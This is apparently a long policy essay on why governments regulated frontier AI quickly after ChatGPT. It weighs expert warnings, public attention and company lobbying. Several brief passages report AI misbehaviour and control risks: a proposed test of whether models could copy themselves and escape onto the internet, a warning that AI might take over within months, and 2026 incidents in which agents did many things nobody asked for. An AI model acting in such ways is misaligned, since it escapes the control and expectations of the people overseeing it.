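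The analysis also dates China's draft rules to about 170 days after ChatGPT's release, or 19 May 2023, but the regulator published them on 11 April, day 132. The mistake doesn't affect the medians, which depend on when a rule took effect. A bigger uncertainty is which Chinese rule to count. Neuillé points to the deep synthesis rules, which China issued just before ChatGPT's release and which took effect on 10 January 2023. Counting them would shorten China's lag to 41 days, but officials wrote them before they had seen ChatGPT, so that figure reflects earlier preparation more than a fast reaction.

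The same analysis argues that AI use has outgrown regulation, because the share of American businesses using AI rose 8.4-fold while the number of federal AI regulations rose 2.4-fold. But the first increase took 32 months and the second took one year. Business use grew about 2.2-fold per year, slightly less than regulation did. The comparison would be weak even with matching periods, since one regulation can cover every business in the country.

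Finally, according to the analysis, no peer-reviewed study has compared AI's regulatory timeline with those of earlier technologies by a consistent method. The analysis's own historical figures are hard to compare. They give 23 years from the first aeroplane flight to a federal law regulating aviation in the United States, 58 from the telephone patent to the creation of a federal communications regulator, and only 4 for nuclear power, which began as a government project.

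*Accountability in AI* (Percy, Dragicevic and colleagues, 2021), published before ChatGPT existed, makes a partial comparison between AI and data protection. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, issued principles on data protection in 1980, and the EU adopted a directive in 1995. For AI, the OECD issued principles in 2019 and the European Commission proposed a law in 2021. The paper estimates that AI was moving towards regulation about twice as fast, after allowing for the possibility that the OECD was late on data protection and early on AI. This compares an adopted law with a draft, but AI was still faster when measured to adoption. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, five years after the OECD's principles, compared with fifteen years for data protection. The EU was therefore already moving faster on AI than it had on data protection before chatbots became popular.

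### Four years on

Comparing the technologies at the same age avoids having to choose a single rule for each. In December 2026 ChatGPT is four years old, and the EU, China, South Korea and California have binding rules on the companies that provide models like those behind it. When Facebook was four, in February 2008, no government had a law aimed at social networks, and even the voluntary pledge on children's safety did not come until a year later. When Bitcoin was four, in January 2013, the European Central Bank had written a report about it, but the US Treasury had not yet issued its guidance.

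Counting from mass use gives the same result. ChatGPT reached 100 million users nearly four years ago. Facebook was at the equivalent point in mid-2012, and the main additions by then were the children's safety pledge and an FTC settlement over privacy.

ITIF's *Will AI regulation avoid past mistakes* (2025) objects that nobody should blame the officials of that time, because policymakers still cannot agree on how to regulate social media and could hardly have agreed twenty years ago, when they knew less. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't change the length of the delay. It also makes the response to AI more surprising, because the EU agreed on duties for general-purpose models within about a year of ChatGPT's release, when officials knew very little about what such models would do.

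The comparison with the web and genetic engineering is much closer. Four years after CERN opened the web, the United States had Section 230 and rules against indecency, though the Supreme Court was about to strike down the indecency rules. Four years after Boyer's announcement, American laboratories were working under NIH's guidelines and Cambridge had its ordinance.

The claim that governments moved faster on AI is therefore only partly true. The EU imposed duties on AI companies sooner after the technology's public debut than it did for any of the other four technologies, and China moved much faster on generative AI than it had on bitcoin. The US Congress, however, has not moved faster on AI than it did on the web. The speed of the response to AI also had a precedent, because scientists and officials set rules for genetic engineering about as quickly, and before any company had sold a product.

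## The view that expert warnings moved governments

In 2023 several of the scientists who had built modern AI warned that it could cause a catastrophe, perhaps human extinction. On one view, these warnings are the main reason governments acted so soon. Few ministers could judge what a frontier model might do, and no government had yet tested one. The scientists giving the warnings were the ones officials would normally have asked for advice, so few people of equal standing could tell a minister that the danger was imaginary.

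### Epistemic communities

The standard theory of how experts influence states comes from the political scientist Peter Haas. In his introduction to a special issue of *International Organization*, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Haas expects them, unlike an interest group, to withdraw from a debate if new evidence undermines their beliefs about causes.

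Experts have the most influence when leaders are uncertain. In one of Haas's cases, the ozone layer, politicians could not work out what their country should want until experts explained the chemistry. But leaders often don't notice how little they understand, and it can take a crisis to change their habits. Experts sometimes cause the shock themselves by publishing an alarming result that reaches the press.

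Experts also need access, which they gain through training and prestige, and their influence lasts longer if some of them take posts inside government. And they need to agree with one another. Haas observes that when scientists split into factions, politicians tend to settle the question on political grounds.

Some leaders consult experts to find out what to do, while others want support for a policy they have already chosen. Even in the second case, experts may steer the policy towards their own goals.

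### The warnings of 2023

ChatGPT was the shock that moved governments. Researchers who study existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, had petitioned the British government for years with little effect. One of them, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University, said in 2023 that he was not sure they had become any better at persuading the government, and that he thought the world had got worse.

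In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Technology executives signed it alongside academics, according to *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* (2024). The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop, and no leading laboratory stopped.

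In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Officials could hardly dismiss him as ignorant of the technology, and he was warning about the results of his own work.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and executives signed, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no policy, so people who disagreed about remedies could still sign it. It gave officials what looked like the agreement Haas thought necessary, but the signatories agreed only on how important the problem was.

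Scientists then took the warning to legislators. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, testified before a Senate panel in July. In September, Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, testified before another Senate panel about existential risks, especially from biological weapons. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". His remark is unusually direct evidence that experts changed how a legislator felt about a technology, though the testimony did not lead to a law.

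### Funded fellows in Washington

Some of the experts and their sympathisers worked inside government offices, partly with philanthropic money. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks to Open Philanthropy, which was funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organisation is close to effective altruism, a movement that studies how money and careers can do the most good, and many effective altruists regard AI as a threat to human survival. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service. American law has let nonprofits pay the salaries of fellows in government since 1970.

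Several Horizon fellows worked close to the people drafting AI bills. The three senators who led on AI for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND more than $15 million in the spring of 2023 for research on AI and biosecurity. That April, Alstott circulated a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties.

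Critics objected to the message and its funding. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and lost privacy, and that licensing would entrench the largest companies. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, saw a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had financial and personal ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

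Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, replied that it had played no active part in selecting, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe. He said it was misguided to think that Open Philanthropy was acting for financial gain, and argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies most. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Politico that the programme pursued no particular policy and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk. However, in a document from August 2022, Open Philanthropy had said that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also welcoming ideological diversity.

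The payments and placements are well documented, but their effect is much harder to trace. One senator's office said its fellow had limited involvement in AI policy, and an aide to the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on a law about semiconductors and science. Congress never passed the licensing scheme that Alstott favoured. The fellowships may matter more in the long run. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page written for donors, reports that every fellow who finished the programme stayed in policy or public service.

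Zwetsloot said he would prefer government offices to have their own permanent experts rather than need fellows. His reasoning is close to Haas's account of why officials turn to outsiders.

### Britain between March and November 2023

Britain is the best case for the view. In a white paper in March 2023, ministers proposed no new AI law or regulator. They left existing regulators to apply broad principles, and mentioned existential risk only briefly, describing it as high-impact but improbable. By November, Britain had hosted a summit on catastrophic risk and set up an institute to test for it.

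In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth argued in the *Financial Times* that a race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. The British government announced a taskforce on foundation models the same month, but its original purpose was to build up the country's own AI industry and capability, not to respond to fears of extinction.

In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), Sunak recalls that they described a technology that was accelerating, with large consequences for government, work and security, and that its speed had surprised even them.

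TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), which draws on two people with knowledge of the meeting, gives Sunak a more active role. In this account, after a polite conversation about economic opportunities, he surprised his visitors by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety did not publish that declaration until about a week after the meeting, so Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have merged two conversations. The accounts differ on who raised the alarm, but in both, the experts in the room ran AI companies.

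Sunak obtained a promise that the three companies would let the government test their models early. Days after the extinction statement, he visited the White House and presented the planned summit as a way to unite world leaders, according to ITPro Today. In a speech in London soon after, he told technology executives that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning about the risks, including the most extreme. He concluded that a country that wanted to lead on AI also had to lead on safety.

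Also in June, the government put Hogarth in charge of the taskforce, with £100 million and direct access to the prime minister. The government said the taskforce would have the same agility and delegated authority as the one that had bought Britain's COVID-19 vaccines. Hogarth shifted the AI taskforce's focus to safety. Bengio became an adviser, and the Center for AI Safety became a partner. Hogarth had been an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He wanted government researchers to be able to do safety work that had so far been possible only inside companies, as TIME's *Ian Hogarth* reported that year.

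Several others who shared these concerns held influential positions. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024) describes Nitarshan Rajkumar, a policy adviser in the technology department, as a leading figure behind the summit. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, became Sunak's representative for it. At a conference of effective altruists that June, Clifford encouraged people worried about AI safety to join the government, because officials and safety researchers knew so little about each other's work. He also cautioned that hyping apocalyptic risks did not usually persuade policymakers.

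Experts influenced the summit's declaration mostly before the event, and officials had settled much of the wording by the time the scientists reached Bletchley Park. Two weeks before the summit, Fortune (2023) reported on a draft that already gave developers of dangerous AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, a phrase that stayed in the final text.

When the UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November, it admitted that the existence of some risks was "contentious and polarising". It defended the decision by citing a remark by I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley, that science fiction sometimes deserves to be taken seriously.

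In Britain, experts changed the purpose of an existing body and then filled many of its posts. The case also fits Haas's description of leaders who consult experts for their own ends, since Sunak wanted Britain to be a leading AI country before he started talking about extinction.

### Disagreement among the experts

Officials could also consult experts who rejected the warnings. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous". Hinton and Bengio, with whom he shared the 2018 Turing Award, disagreed. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the warnings as "speculative science fiction" and asked how likely the feared events were and on what evidence. He had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in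 2022, so critics of the extinction argument had reached the US government before its proponents did.

Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day at Bletchley and heard what he called a very polite but fundamental disagreement. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he divides the experts into people who feared extinction, people who expected AI to be mostly benign, and a middle group, including himself, who saw separate, manageable security problems. He adds that experts can be wrong in good faith. Ten or twenty years earlier, governments prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came and paid less attention to the ordinary software flaws that let criminals steal data on an industrial scale.

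Haas's theory is compatible with some of this disagreement, because an epistemic community need not include a whole profession. He writes that economists are a profession, but that a group of them, such as the Keynesians, could form an epistemic community. The researchers who feared catastrophe similarly shared values and a practical aim. It is less clear that they shared standards of evidence. There was no accepted test for whether the risk of extinction was high or low, so it is hard to say what finding would have made them withdraw from the debate.

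The theory also predicts that when experts disagree, politicians will settle the dispute politically, and the US government's response seems to fit this. Biden's executive order of October 2023 combined reporting on dangerous models with measures on privacy, civil rights and workers, so each camp got part of what it wanted. At Bletchley, Vice-President Kamala Harris put more weight on practical problems than on existential risk, though she did not dismiss the latter.

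Relying on one country's experience can also mislead. Cross (2013) criticises earlier research for concentrating on scientists and on single cases in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*. Every government had access to the letters of 2023, yet only Britain reorganised its AI policy around them so quickly. The letters also cannot explain the earliest binding acts, because Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT over personal data and China's draft rules dealt largely with content.

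### Earlier technologies had fewer alarmed inventors

The makers of the internet, social media and cryptocurrency did not raise a comparable alarm at the start. Vinton Cerf, who helped design one of the internet's basic protocols, said in 2019 that he and his colleagues had not imagined people would deliberately abuse the network. Bitcoin's anonymous creator stopped communicating with other developers in about 2011. Some early Facebook insiders turned against social media, but only after it had well over a billion users.

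Genetic engineering is the only earlier case in which the inventors gave early warnings, and American rules followed within three years. Frontier AI is the second case in which a fast response followed such warnings. But Congress also passed its internet indecency law within three years, and it didn't need computer scientists to warn it about pornography.

Expert warnings seem to explain what the rules covered better than how quickly governments made them. Early rules on the internet, social media and cryptocurrency dealt mainly with harms that were already visible, such as indecent material, bullying and money laundering. In genetic engineering and frontier AI, officials also acted on disasters that had not happened. They probably would not have done so if scientists had not described those disasters to them.

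### Urgency without the remedies

Governments adopted the experts' sense of urgency much more readily than their proposals.

| Proposal | Supporters | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | Signatories of the March 2023 letter | No government ordered a pause |
| Require a licence to develop advanced AI | Alstott and others at RAND | Neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament passed such a law |
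| Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Signatories of the May 2023 statement | 28 countries and the EU recognised possible "catastrophic" harm at Bletchley |
| Bring safety researchers into government | Hogarth and Clifford | Britain and the United States set up institutes that test models with the companies' consent |

Biden's reporting rules came closest to giving an expert proposal legal force. The March letter had called on governments to track highly capable systems and large concentrations of computing power, and his executive order required companies to report both.

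A week before the summit, Sunak said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", which the New Statesman linked to his hope of attracting the European headquarters of large AI companies. By May 2026 the institute he founded had about 100 employees and £360 million of government funding, but companies still did not tell its researchers how they had trained their best models.

Early negotiations over access show how little the government could demand. Officials first asked for the models' weights, which would have let them examine the systems more deeply. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, and the government dropped the request when it found that it could run its tests through a chat interface. TIME reports that officials came to see keeping the companies friendly as more important than pressing them. In return, the companies agreed not to keep logs of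 the institute's tests.

### The warnings of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public, fearing that it could find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. The New York Times reported that by May the Trump administration was considering rules similar to the British approach for vetting models. The order Trump signed in June made such testing voluntary. It focused on cybersecurity, which suggests that findings like these had some influence on it.

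The broader warnings of that autumn were at least as stark as those of 2023. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was doing more of the research. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, warned of a meaningful risk that AI would take over within six to twelve months. Meta's chief AI officer doubted that humanity could keep control of AI that improved itself without constraints.

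Many proposals appeared around the same time as these warnings. Kornbluh, who supports much stronger regulation, listed them at the end of November. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs wanted government-assigned testers to check models before release or broad internal use. Senator Mark Kelly's plan would give federal agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires, similar to the containment levels biologists work under. Experts commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended that the state be able to order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

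Trump, however, had recently said in China that the United States opposed "anything to control" the technology. His only threat of agency action that week was to have the financial regulator require that the technology be called "Super Intelligence". His administration had responded within weeks to evidence about what particular models could do to computer networks, but it had not imposed a general duty on developers in response to forecasts that AI might escape human control.

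## The view that public attention to chatbots moved governments

On this view, governments acted because ChatGPT made AI a public issue within weeks of its release in November 2022, and officials needed an answer when voters and journalists asked what they would do about it. Ministers who had previously needed a briefing to see what advanced AI could do could now open a web page and type a question.

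Some legislators tried ChatGPT soon after its release. In January 2023, Representative Jake Auchincloss read a speech written by ChatGPT on the floor of the US House. The same month, Ted Lieu, later a sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act, used it to write a resolution urging Congress to focus on AI.

This view overlaps with the one about expert warnings, because scientists who feared AI were taken much more seriously once ChatGPT was famous. The views differ on whether governments would have acted without those warnings. Italy's regulator probably would have, since its case followed wide press coverage and did not concern extinction.

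### Policy windows and focusing events

The political scientist John Kingdon developed a theory of why governments take up some problems and ignore others. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, summarises it as three streams that run separately through a political system. The first consists of problems that people think the government should solve, the second of proposals that specialists have worked out, and the third of politics, including elections, interest groups and the public mood. When the three come together, a policy window opens for a short time, and people who have been waiting with a favoured proposal try to get it adopted before the window closes.

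Kingdon thought that problems often need a focusing event, something sudden and widely noticed, to push them onto the agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his three examples: a disaster, a powerful symbol, and a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, considers this too broad. For him, the event must be sudden and rare, it must cause harm or reveal possible harm to a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of it at almost the same time.

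ChatGPT's release easily meets Kingdon's definition, since it was a symbol and something policymakers could experience themselves. It only partly meets Birkland's, because although the release was sudden and people heard about it at about the same time, it harmed no particular group, and people disagreed about what future harm it revealed.

The EU provides the best evidence for this view. Legislators were already negotiating a bill when ChatGPT appeared, so they had a text to amend, and they wanted to finish before the European elections of June 2024. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) reports that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised them. The Council adopted its position too soon after the release for the chatbot to have made much difference, and Parliament adopted a stricter one six months later, which allows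 a rough before-and-after comparison. Parliament may have wanted stricter rules than the Council anyway, so attention might not explain the whole difference. But an article in Tech Policy Press describes the new regime for general-purpose AI as a response to a technological shift during the negotiations.

In the United States, Congress took up the issue but did not legislate. Signé describes a later version of Kingdon's theory that allows for this by splitting the policy window in two. During the agenda window, a problem and a possible solution come together and the government starts to consider them. During the decision window, supporters must assemble a majority, and party divisions or a veto can stop them. The number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose sevenfold in 2023, which shows that the agenda window was open. But Republicans controlled the House, Democrats controlled the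 Senate, and no proposal had broad support in both. President Biden could act that October because his executive order did not need congressional votes.

China fits the view worst. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there, and Chinese officials do not face competitive elections, yet the country's internet regulator published draft rules within five months of the chatbot's release. Officials had noticed ChatGPT, and Chinese companies were hurrying to release their own chatbots, starting with Baidu in March 2023. The attention of officials and companies therefore probably mattered more than that of voters.

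### How much attention there was

The well-known figure of 100 million ChatGPT users in two months is an estimate by the investment bank UBS. Cyprus Mail (2023) reported that UBS estimated ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023, with an average of about 13 million visitors a day, more than double December's level. TikTok took about nine months from its global launch to reach the same total. UBS based its estimate partly on traffic data from Similarweb, which measures website visits (Similarweb, *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*).

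OpenAI announced 100 million weekly users in November 2023, so ChatGPT must have passed 100 million monthly users by then. Even if it took eleven months, it spread about five times as fast as Facebook. The later date would do more to weaken the sceptics' claim that the EU was slow relative to AI's adoption. The EU's 32 months would be about three times as long as ChatGPT took to reach 100 million monthly users, instead of sixteen times, and that ratio would be slightly better than the EU's ratio for Facebook.

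News coverage grew even more clearly. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Coverage rose tenfold from an already historically high level. Articles also referred more often to experts and political leaders, and more often associated AI with danger. The sample excludes paywalled newspapers such as *The New York Times*, which politicians may be more likely to read.

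Public opinion also shifted, although few people had used ChatGPT. The Pew Research Center found in March 2023 that 14 percent of American adults had tried it. The share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in December 2022 to 52 percent in August 2023. Most of the concerned adults must have formed their opinion without using the chatbot.

Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans thought the United States should set up safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. But "guardrails" could mean almost anything, and people can favour them without caring enough to change their vote.

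### Did attention lead to regulation?

Attention and regulation both rose after ChatGPT, but that does not show that one caused the other. The informal 2026 analysis that measured response lags also examined this question, using worldwide news coverage, Google searches and a hand-coded list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025.

Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month afterwards. At those rates, the list would contain only about 14 events from before the release and 37 from after, so adding a few missed early measures would noticeably reduce the increase. Some of the later events, such as the adoption of the AI Act, may have had causes that predate ChatGPT.

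The analysis then tested whether changes in one series could predict changes in another. Search interest predicted more positive news coverage (p = 0.006), so if there were no real link, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about 6 times in 1,000. Coverage did not predict search interest (p = 0.905). The results suggest that journalists followed the public's curiosity more than they created it. But a high p-value does not rule out an effect, and news coverage could still have influenced officials without making more people search for AI.

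The most important test of this view could not establish whether public attention predicted regulation or whether laws, news coverage and new models were all just rising at the same time. Once the analysis included search interest, the volume of news coverage added no predictive power.

The period with the fastest growth in regulation also had the most positive sustained coverage of AI. Ryazanov and colleagues found a greater emphasis on danger, which seems to conflict with this. But enthusiastic articles can still mention risks, and the two samples cover different outlets and periods. If both findings are right, governments may respond to a technology's prominence even when most of the news about it is good.

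Better evidence on whether legislators follow the public comes from before ChatGPT. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, compared about 4.9 million public tweets about AI from 2017 to 2019 with 1,477 tweets by members of Congress. Public attention predicted later attention in Congress, and this was the strongest link found among the public, the press and Congress. It held only for discussion of AI in general or of its economic side, not for discussion of ethics and social harm. The study also measured tweets, which take far less effort than passing laws, and Schiff cautions that its methods offer only limited evidence of causation.

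A much smaller group than ChatGPT's users may also have set the terms of the debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined 74 opinion pieces about AI in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Academics wrote 31 of them and politicians wrote 14. The sample is small, and editors of opinion pages probably favour people with credentials. Still, it suggests that public attention gave experts a bigger audience, which makes it hard to separate the influence of public attention from that of experts.

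### What changed in parliaments

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) studied speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament and the parliaments of Singapore and Switzerland. It found that debate about AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, mainly because of concerns about ethics and regulation. Yet by the end of 2024, only the EU had adopted a general law with duties for the developers of AI models. Public attention can help explain why all four legislatures debated AI, but not why their laws differed so much.

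The European Parliament talked more about AI without changing its basic view of it. Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that Parliament's narratives about AI remained largely unchanged from 2020 to 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary from the German research centre CAIS. Throughout, Parliament presented AI as something that coordinated regulation could govern. In *Contrasting AI Narratives in Parliaments*, Goldmann describes 18 of Parliament's documents from those years, in which narratives about controlling the technology were the most common.

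This weakens the idea that ChatGPT persuaded Europeans to regulate AI, because they already intended to. ChatGPT mostly gave them another kind of system to cover. It also brought some new topics into the discussion. *Post-GPT Policy* (Kajava, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) found that EU policy documents and media articles emphasised cybersecurity, AI education and the unequal distribution of computing power.

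### AlphaGo and social media

Public attention was not enough to make governments start regulating AI in 2016. That March, tens of millions of people watched AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. News coverage of AI was already rising steeply, according to earlier studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review.

Governments responded to AlphaGo mainly with money. Within days, South Korea announced about a trillion won for AI research, and the following year China published a national plan for developing the technology. AlphaGo led to hardly any binding rules, probably because it could only play Go and the public could not use it, so a regulator would have had little to forbid. ChatGPT, by contrast, could write a pupil's homework or falsely state that a real person had committed a made-up crime, so officials could easily see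 how it affected their responsibilities.

Social media had billions of users, yet governments took many years to pass general laws on it, so widespread use alone is not enough to make governments act quickly. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (Belli, 2026), a former Twitter researcher recalls that people signed up in large numbers while parents, researchers and policymakers worried about harm. Strong privacy laws were rare and came long after the companies had established their business models.

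Social media also drew sudden public attention at times, which weakens the possible reply that Facebook grew too gradually for everyone to notice it at once. In March 2018 journalists revealed that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, testified before Congress the next month, but the United States still has no comprehensive federal privacy law.

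### Regulation without a disaster

Major safety laws have often followed deaths or visible damage. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people, and Congress created a new aviation agency two years later. The first federal aviation law, in 1926, was an exception because the industry had asked for it. DeLeo and colleagues cite the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

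AI regulation, like the rules on genetic engineering, accelerated without a comparable disaster. This is some of the best evidence for the view, because it suggests that a popular product can put a technology on the agenda as an accident usually does. But after an accident, legislators also know who was hurt and what went wrong. After ChatGPT's release, they had to choose which problem to address, which may be why the first measures in Italy, China and the United States dealt with such different things.

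Even repeated disasters do not guarantee a law. DeLeo and colleagues note that school shootings regularly attract attention but seldom change policy.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, did many things that nobody had asked them to do. By late September, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of such episodes, and OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July, according to Parekh. These incidents are another test of the view that public attention moved governments. They come closer to Birkland's idea of a focusing event than ChatGPT's release did, because they revealed a possible harm.

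Politicians noticed the public's attention to AI, but Congress passed no law on frontier AI. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported that Congress returned from its recess on 14 September to urgent warnings that AI could spin out of control, but with little agreement on whether or how to intervene. The technology industry was itself warning urgently about potential harm, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders told CNN that AI had become a major issue in the midterm campaign. Lieu, who had asked Congress to focus on AI in 2023, proposed his kill switch after one of the summer's most serious incidents but could not get enough support.

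Kingdon's theory can explain this outcome. The problem was prominent and Congress had dozens of proposals, but the politics were unfavourable. President Trump argued that regulation would slow innovation and help China, and had called AI safety risks a "hoax", Parekh reports. DeLeo and colleagues add that on very divisive issues, more attention can lead advocates to flood the debate with their own versions of the problem. The sponsors of the 2026 proposals disagreed about what had gone wrong.

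But a theory that can explain both action and inaction is hard to disprove. Signé notes a similar criticism, that the theory is so flexible it may describe events better than it predicts them.

The European Commission's reaction is a more useful comparison because it had also responded to a surge of attention in 2023. On 4 September 2026 its president, Ursula von der Leyen, gathered senior officials to prepare her annual policy speech, and AI dominated the discussion. By the end of the month, the commissioners had not decided whether to propose tougher rules. Doing so would mean starting a new bill or reopening a law the EU had only just begun to enforce, whereas in 2023 it could amend an AI bill that was still unfinished.

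American voters were also worried about the data centres that power AI. In a *New York Times* poll that Parekh cites, 61 percent of likely voters opposed building them. The weak measure on electricity costs that News From The States described matched this concern. In Schiff's earlier data, too, Congress followed the public on AI's economic effects but not on its ethical risks, although the economic discussion was mostly about growth and jobs.

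## The view that AI companies shaped and sped the response

AI companies could have sped up the response by asking governments for rules, and they could have shaped it by pushing for rules that were weak or suited them. One company can do both, but the two claims need different evidence. If companies sped up the response, governments should have acted soon after the requests, and sooner than they would have otherwise. If companies shaped it, proposals should have changed in their favour before governments adopted them.

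### The requests of 2023

On 4 May 2023 the White House invited the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to discuss AI. It left out Meta, Facebook's parent company, because it wanted only firms "currently leading in the space" (Mollman 2023, *The White House on why Mark Zuckerberg wasn’t invited*).

Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate panel to regulate his industry. He proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and independent auditors would check that companies complied. Senator Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming before senators to plead for regulation.

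Then, on 21 July, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their own staff and outsiders test new models for dangerous abilities before release, protect the models' weights from theft, share information about risks, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Most of these promises applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so they required little of the companies at first. The companies intended to keep them until binding rules covered the same issues.

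Biden signed his executive order 101 days later. It required developers of the largest models to report the results of the kind of testing they had promised in July. The order was probably easier to write because the companies had already publicly agreed that such tests were reasonable, so they could hardly argue that reporting the results was impossible.

Other governments had begun to respond before Altman testified. Italy acted against ChatGPT in March, China published draft rules in April, and two European Parliament committees approved duties for foundation models on 11 May, five days before the hearing. Congress never created the agency he asked for. The companies' requests for regulation may have hastened the American executive order, but they cannot explain the first measures elsewhere.

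### Why a company might want rules

Economists have long been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for instance to keep out new competitors. When an industry shapes its own rules to serve its interests, the result is usually called regulatory capture.

A licensing requirement could protect OpenAI from competitors. In early May 2023, a leaked memo by a Google researcher warned that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting advantage over free, open-source models. A costly licensing process would have given both companies such an advantage. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) makes a similar point about more recent proposals, noting that the leading developers already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to complete a complex certification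 process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Altman told the senators, however, that rules should not burden small companies, and the threshold in Biden's order was high enough to exempt nearly all of them. This lowers the barrier for most firms, but not for one trying to reach the frontier.

Companies also have less hostile reasons to support regulation. Banks and hospitals may hesitate to buy a product that has not been independently checked, so oversight can increase sales. A single national standard is cheaper to follow than fifty state laws. Some executives may also be afraid of what AI could do, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the May 2023 statement on extinction. A developer that wants to be careful has reason to ask for a rule that also slows its competitors.

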